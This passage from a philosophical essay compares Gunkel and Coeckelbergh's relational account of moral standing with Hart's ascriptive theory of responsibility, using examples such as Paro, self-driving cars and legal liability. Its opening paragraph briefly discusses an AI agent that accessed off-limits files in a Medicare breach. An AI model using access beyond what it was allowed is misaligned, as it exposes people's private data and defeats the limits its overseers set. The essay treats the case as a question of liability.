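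Making excuses on the agent's behalf is pointless at present, because no court can punish it. If the Australian Parliament made such agents liable in future, it would have to decide which pleas to allow them, such as whether an ambiguous instruction counts as a mistake, or a malfunction as something like insanity. Parliament could answer these questions as it liked, but it could not decide by statute whether an agent was able to recognise that files were off limits and leave them alone. On Hart's later view, punishing an agent without that ability would be unfair. The agent's liability also would not excuse anyone for what happened after the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that reveal worries and delays in Canberra, and people were responsible for those delays whatever the agent did in June.

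## Do Gunkel's and Coeckelbergh's accounts of moral standing rest on Hart's idea?

After the Medicare breach, people asked who should answer for what an AI agent had done. The question of moral standing is whether anybody owes anything to such an agent, for instance whether deleting it could wrong it. David Gunkel, of Northern Illinois University, and Mark Coeckelbergh, of the University of Vienna, argue in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025) that moral standing arises in the relations between entities, so people do not discover it by examining an entity. Their view resembles Hart's from 1949 in a limited way, but there is no sign that they took the idea from him.

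### The case against looking for properties

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject what Coeckelbergh calls the properties approach, in which a philosopher names a property that is enough for moral standing and then checks whether an entity has it. In their arguments about animals, Peter Singer uses the capacity to suffer and Tom Regan uses being the "subject of a life". On either view, one would decide whether a robot has moral standing by asking what the robot is like.

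Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, doubts that anyone can carry out this procedure. Nobody can observe another being's suffering or consciousness directly, so claims that a robot has or lacks them stay open to dispute. There is also no "Book of Values" in which to look up which property matters. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also question the authority of those who set the criteria. Humans set them, and powerful groups have used criteria such as rationality to justify mistreating those who supposedly fell short.

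These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that standing depends on something other than properties. A doctor may be unable to tell whether an unresponsive patient is in pain, but it still matters whether the patient is. Defenders of the properties approach can also act on probabilities. Jeff Sebo, for example, argues that a high probability of sentience is enough to give an AI system moral status. Coeckelbergh weakens the argument from doubt when he accepts the philosopher Steve Torrance's remark that the demand for absolute certainty belongs to the way of thinking Coeckelbergh wants to leave behind. If people can know other beings well enough without certainty, they can know well enough that dogs suffer.

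Coeckelbergh also complains that the properties approach makes ordinary behaviour puzzling. People who own Pleo, a robotic dinosaur, or Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal, stroke it, talk to it and take care not to drop it, though they usually know it is a machine. On the properties approach they are simply mistaken, and Coeckelbergh wants an account that takes their experience more seriously. He is right that the behaviour needs explaining, but explaining why people are gentle with Paro doesn't show that they owe it gentleness, just as readers can grieve for characters in novels without owing them anything.

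### Standing that grows

The relational approach reverses the usual order, in which people identify a being's properties and then decide whether it has moral standing. According to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, people first meet another being in some relation and respond to it as something that counts or doesn't, and only afterwards "find" the properties that seem to justify the response. This is often true to life. A family is kind to a new puppy without first establishing that it is sentient.

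Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reach this view in different ways. Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher for whom ethics begins when the "face" of another person makes a demand on me, before I have put that person into any category. Levinas had only humans in mind, but Gunkel asks whether an animal or a robot could make such a demand too. Coeckelbergh is more interested in how people's language, their way of living together and the technology around them shape their response. On his view, someone who calls a robot "it" or "just a machine" has already taken a moral position.

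Neither of these starting points implies that today's robots have moral standing. Coeckelbergh says he makes no claim about whether they do, and he personally doubts that relations with robots will ever involve such strong demands on people. Gunkel goes further and holds that the roles robots play in society should determine their moral and legal standing.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have also differed over whether people can choose who has moral standing. In 2013 Coeckelbergh objected to Gunkel's talk of deciding whom to include, and wrote that moral standing "can neither be declared nor decided" but has to grow. In their joint chapter, however, they write that standing depends partly on how "we decide to respond", and they endorse the idea of moral status declarations. This difference matters for the comparison with Hart because a standing that people declare is more like a verdict than one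 that grows like a custom, which nobody in particular enacted.

### A common source in Austin

Hart's 1949 paper is not in the reference lists of Coeckelbergh's 2013 article, the joint chapter, Gunkel's *Mind the gap* (2017) or Coeckelbergh and Loh's *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (2020). Hart's name appears in the lists of the article and the chapter only because he co-edited the edition of Jeremy Bentham that they cite. Both authors have written several books, so these four lists can't prove that neither has ever cited the paper, but anyone who claims that it influenced them would have to find the evidence elsewhere.

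Hart and Coeckelbergh do have a source in common, J.L. Austin. In 2023 Coeckelbergh restated the relational view using Austin's performative utterances and John Searle's account of how declarations create social facts such as money. On this version, people help to create moral standing by declaring it, and must keep performing it to keep it real. Searle had objected to theories like Hart's, but his objection was about what sentences mean, so it is compatible with his view that declarations can create facts.

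The embedding objection doesn't apply directly to the older relational view, because that view isn't a theory about what sentences mean. Suppose someone says, "If this robot has moral standing, we shouldn't scrap it." A relational theorist can say that "has moral standing" refers to the robot's place in a web of relations, whether or not the phrase appears in an "if" clause.

The performative version is more open to objection. *Is moral status done with words?* (2024), a reply to Coeckelbergh, attributes to him the claim that saying something has moral status is equivalent to declaring that it does. If such sentences meant that, the account could not explain what the speaker who wonders about scrapping the robot means, because she declares nothing. Coeckelbergh could avoid this problem as Wojtczak can, by allowing that a declaration creates a status and that later statements describe it.

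He would still have to explain how the declarations work. *Is moral status done with words?* objects that individual declarations of moral status are likely to fail because they don't conform to the established conventions of moral discourse. A registrar can marry a couple by declaring them married because a rule gives the words that effect. No rule does this for a woman who announces that her vacuum cleaner now has moral standing, and her neighbours will probably ask her why she thinks so.

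Coeckelbergh's view looks most plausible for declarations of human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 gave campaigners a text to cite against governments, and people must keep invoking it for it to protect anyone. Yet its first article says human beings are born equal in dignity and rights, which means they had this equality before anyone voted on the text. Coeckelbergh considers a weaker version of his view, in which people create moral standing only as a social fact, and what they truly owe one another is a separate matter. He doubts that the two can be separated. If they can, a defender of the properties approach could accept the weaker version without changing their own view.

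### Answering for machines, and to them

Hart wrote about people's responsibility for what they have done, whereas Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write mostly about beings to whom people might owe something. A being can have moral standing without being responsible for anything, as a newborn baby does. So even if Hart's theory of responsibility were completely successful, it would not settle the moral standing of babies, dogs or robots. The half of his 1949 paper about rights is a little closer to their subject, but his examples there are a watch and a field, and the rights belong to their owners.

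But Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have also written about responsibility. Gunkel starts from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's observation that "responsibility" goes back to the verb "to respond", and asks who can answer for what a robot does. The usual reply is that a robot is a tool, so its designer, maker or user must answer for it. Gunkel thinks this reply suits corkscrews better than self-driving cars, which replace the driver. In February 2016 the US road safety regulator told Google that it would interpret "driver" as the self-driving system rather than any of the occupants.

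The regulator's letter looks like an ascription of the kind Hart described, because an authority gave the software a position under existing rules without asking whether the software could understand them. But the position was narrow. In the vocabulary Hart used by 1967, the regulator gave the software something like a role, and a definition of "driver" in vehicle regulations doesn't determine who pays after a crash.

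Coeckelbergh and Loh come closest to Hart's own words. They write that when we call someone responsible for killing another person, we usually don't want to state "a simple fact". We want the accused to explain herself and accept her guilt. They say that someone who calls the sun responsible for melting candle wax is speaking metaphorically, because the sun can't explain itself. For this point they cite German writers on responsibility.

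Coeckelbergh and Loh's view is less like Hart's than it seems. "She is responsible for his death" contains the word "responsible", so it's no surprise that people use it to hold her responsible. Hart made the same claim about "He did it", which doesn't contain the word, and Geach and Pitcher attacked him for that. One can agree with Coeckelbergh and Loh and still think that "She killed him" is a plain description.

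Coeckelbergh and Loh analyse responsibility as a relation with five places. For example, a thief answers for a theft, to a judge, towards the owner of the stolen book, under the criminal code. On the traditional view, the thief must also be able to communicate, act autonomously and exercise judgement, and people have these abilities in different degrees. When a self-driving car causes a death, it may be unclear who or what fills the thief's place. Coeckelbergh and Loh suggest starting instead from the person affected, who corresponds to the owner of the book. Following Levinas, they say that there is then no question about who is responsible: "I am responsible." They take from the French sociologist Bruno Latour the idea that people could also answer to non-humans, with humans speaking on the non-humans' behalf.

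People may be answerable to machines, but Coeckelbergh and Loh are "not sure" that machines can be responsible in any of the senses they discuss. This asymmetry is acceptable, and it already holds for babies. The problem is the answer "I am". It is good for a passer-by to think this when a car has hit someone, since he may then stop and help, but a court can't use it to decide whether the owner or the manufacturer should compensate the victim. The responsibility gap therefore remains. Coeckelbergh and Loh admit that an ethics of personal encounters doesn't extend easily to global problems, and they present their proposal as something to explore rather than a finished theory.

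### What could defeat a relational ascription?

The relational approach treats facts in nearly the opposite way from Hart. Hart's judge finds out what happened before deciding whether the defendant is liable. In Gunkel's and Coeckelbergh's accounts, people respond first and supply the justifying facts later, which would be prejudging the case if a judge did it.

Hart's ascriptions also come with recognised defences, such as accident. It's much less clear what would make anyone take back a relational ascription of moral standing. Suppose an elderly man treats his Paro as a companion. Pointing out that it is a machine makes no difference, because he knew that already. It would be odd if Paro lost its moral standing because he got bored with it, and worse if a dog lost its standing in that way. A relational theorist could reply that the dog still has relations with other people and animals.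 That may preserve the standing of most dogs, but the standing of a dog that nobody wants and no other animal knows still seems rather precarious.

Coeckelbergh does think that some ways of seeing an entity are better than others, but he says that people have to judge this in particular situations, and he offers no list of defences. One obvious candidate is manipulation. A company could give a robot large eyes and a recorded whimper so that its owners feel cruel when they switch it off. Most people would see this as a good reason to discount what the owners feel. It is a good reason because the robot is not in pain. If it were, the company's motives would not be a reason to ignore the whimper. The defence that seems most natural therefore relies on a property of the robot.

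### Relativism and the return of properties

Critics such as Vincent Müller say that without fixed criteria, moral standing will vary from one society to the next and anything will be permissible. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that a society without fixed criteria still has standards, which its members have to work out together and keep renewing. They add that moral standing, once established, is a social fact that individuals can't change by thinking differently. Within a given community, only some claims about moral standing will make sense.

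This answers the charge that anything goes, but not the more serious worry that a whole society may be wrong. In a slave-owning society, the low standing of slaves was a stable social fact, and it made perfect sense in the owners' language. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want their approach to help people criticise exclusions like this one, and Levinas gives them a better way to do that than social facts do. They can say that the enslaved person made a moral demand on everyone who met him, regardless of the law or how people spoke about him. But then he had a moral standing that his society's practices had not given him and could not take away, which is very different from the idea that people create moral standing by declaring it.

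Another objection is that the approach is still human-centred. Henrik Skaug Sætra called it "neo-anthropocentric" in the title of a 2021 article, whereas Gunkel and Coeckelbergh count freedom from human-centred bias among its strengths. Coeckelbergh emphasises that humans ascribe moral standing, but the objection has force only if a being's standing depends on that ascription. Humans also study the planets, which would exist without them. A deep-sea octopus that never meets a human has relations with other animals, and an ecological version of the approach could count those. But Coeckelbergh gives more weight to the relation between a being and the humans who consider its standing, and the octopus has no such relation.

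Sætra also argues that the relational approach is a properties approach in disguise, because how people relate to something depends on its properties. People cuddle Paro because it is soft and responds to them. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to abolish properties, and that what matters for them is how properties appear to people within a relation. They also suggest that the properties approach might just as well be a relational approach in disguise.

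Sven Nyholm's version of the objection is harder to turn against the objector. He concedes that Gunkel is probably right that people don't usually list a being's properties before deciding how to treat it. But he still thinks that properties, especially mental ones, help determine which treatment is appropriate. The family with the puppy never asked whether it was sentient, but kicking it would be wrong largely because it would cause the puppy pain.

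Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply, following Kant, that people have access only to how a thing appears, not to what it is in itself. But people can use some appearances to correct others. An owner who opens up the whimpering robot, finds the speaker and stops worrying about its pain has learned something that bears on how she should treat the robot, even though she hasn't reached the thing in itself.
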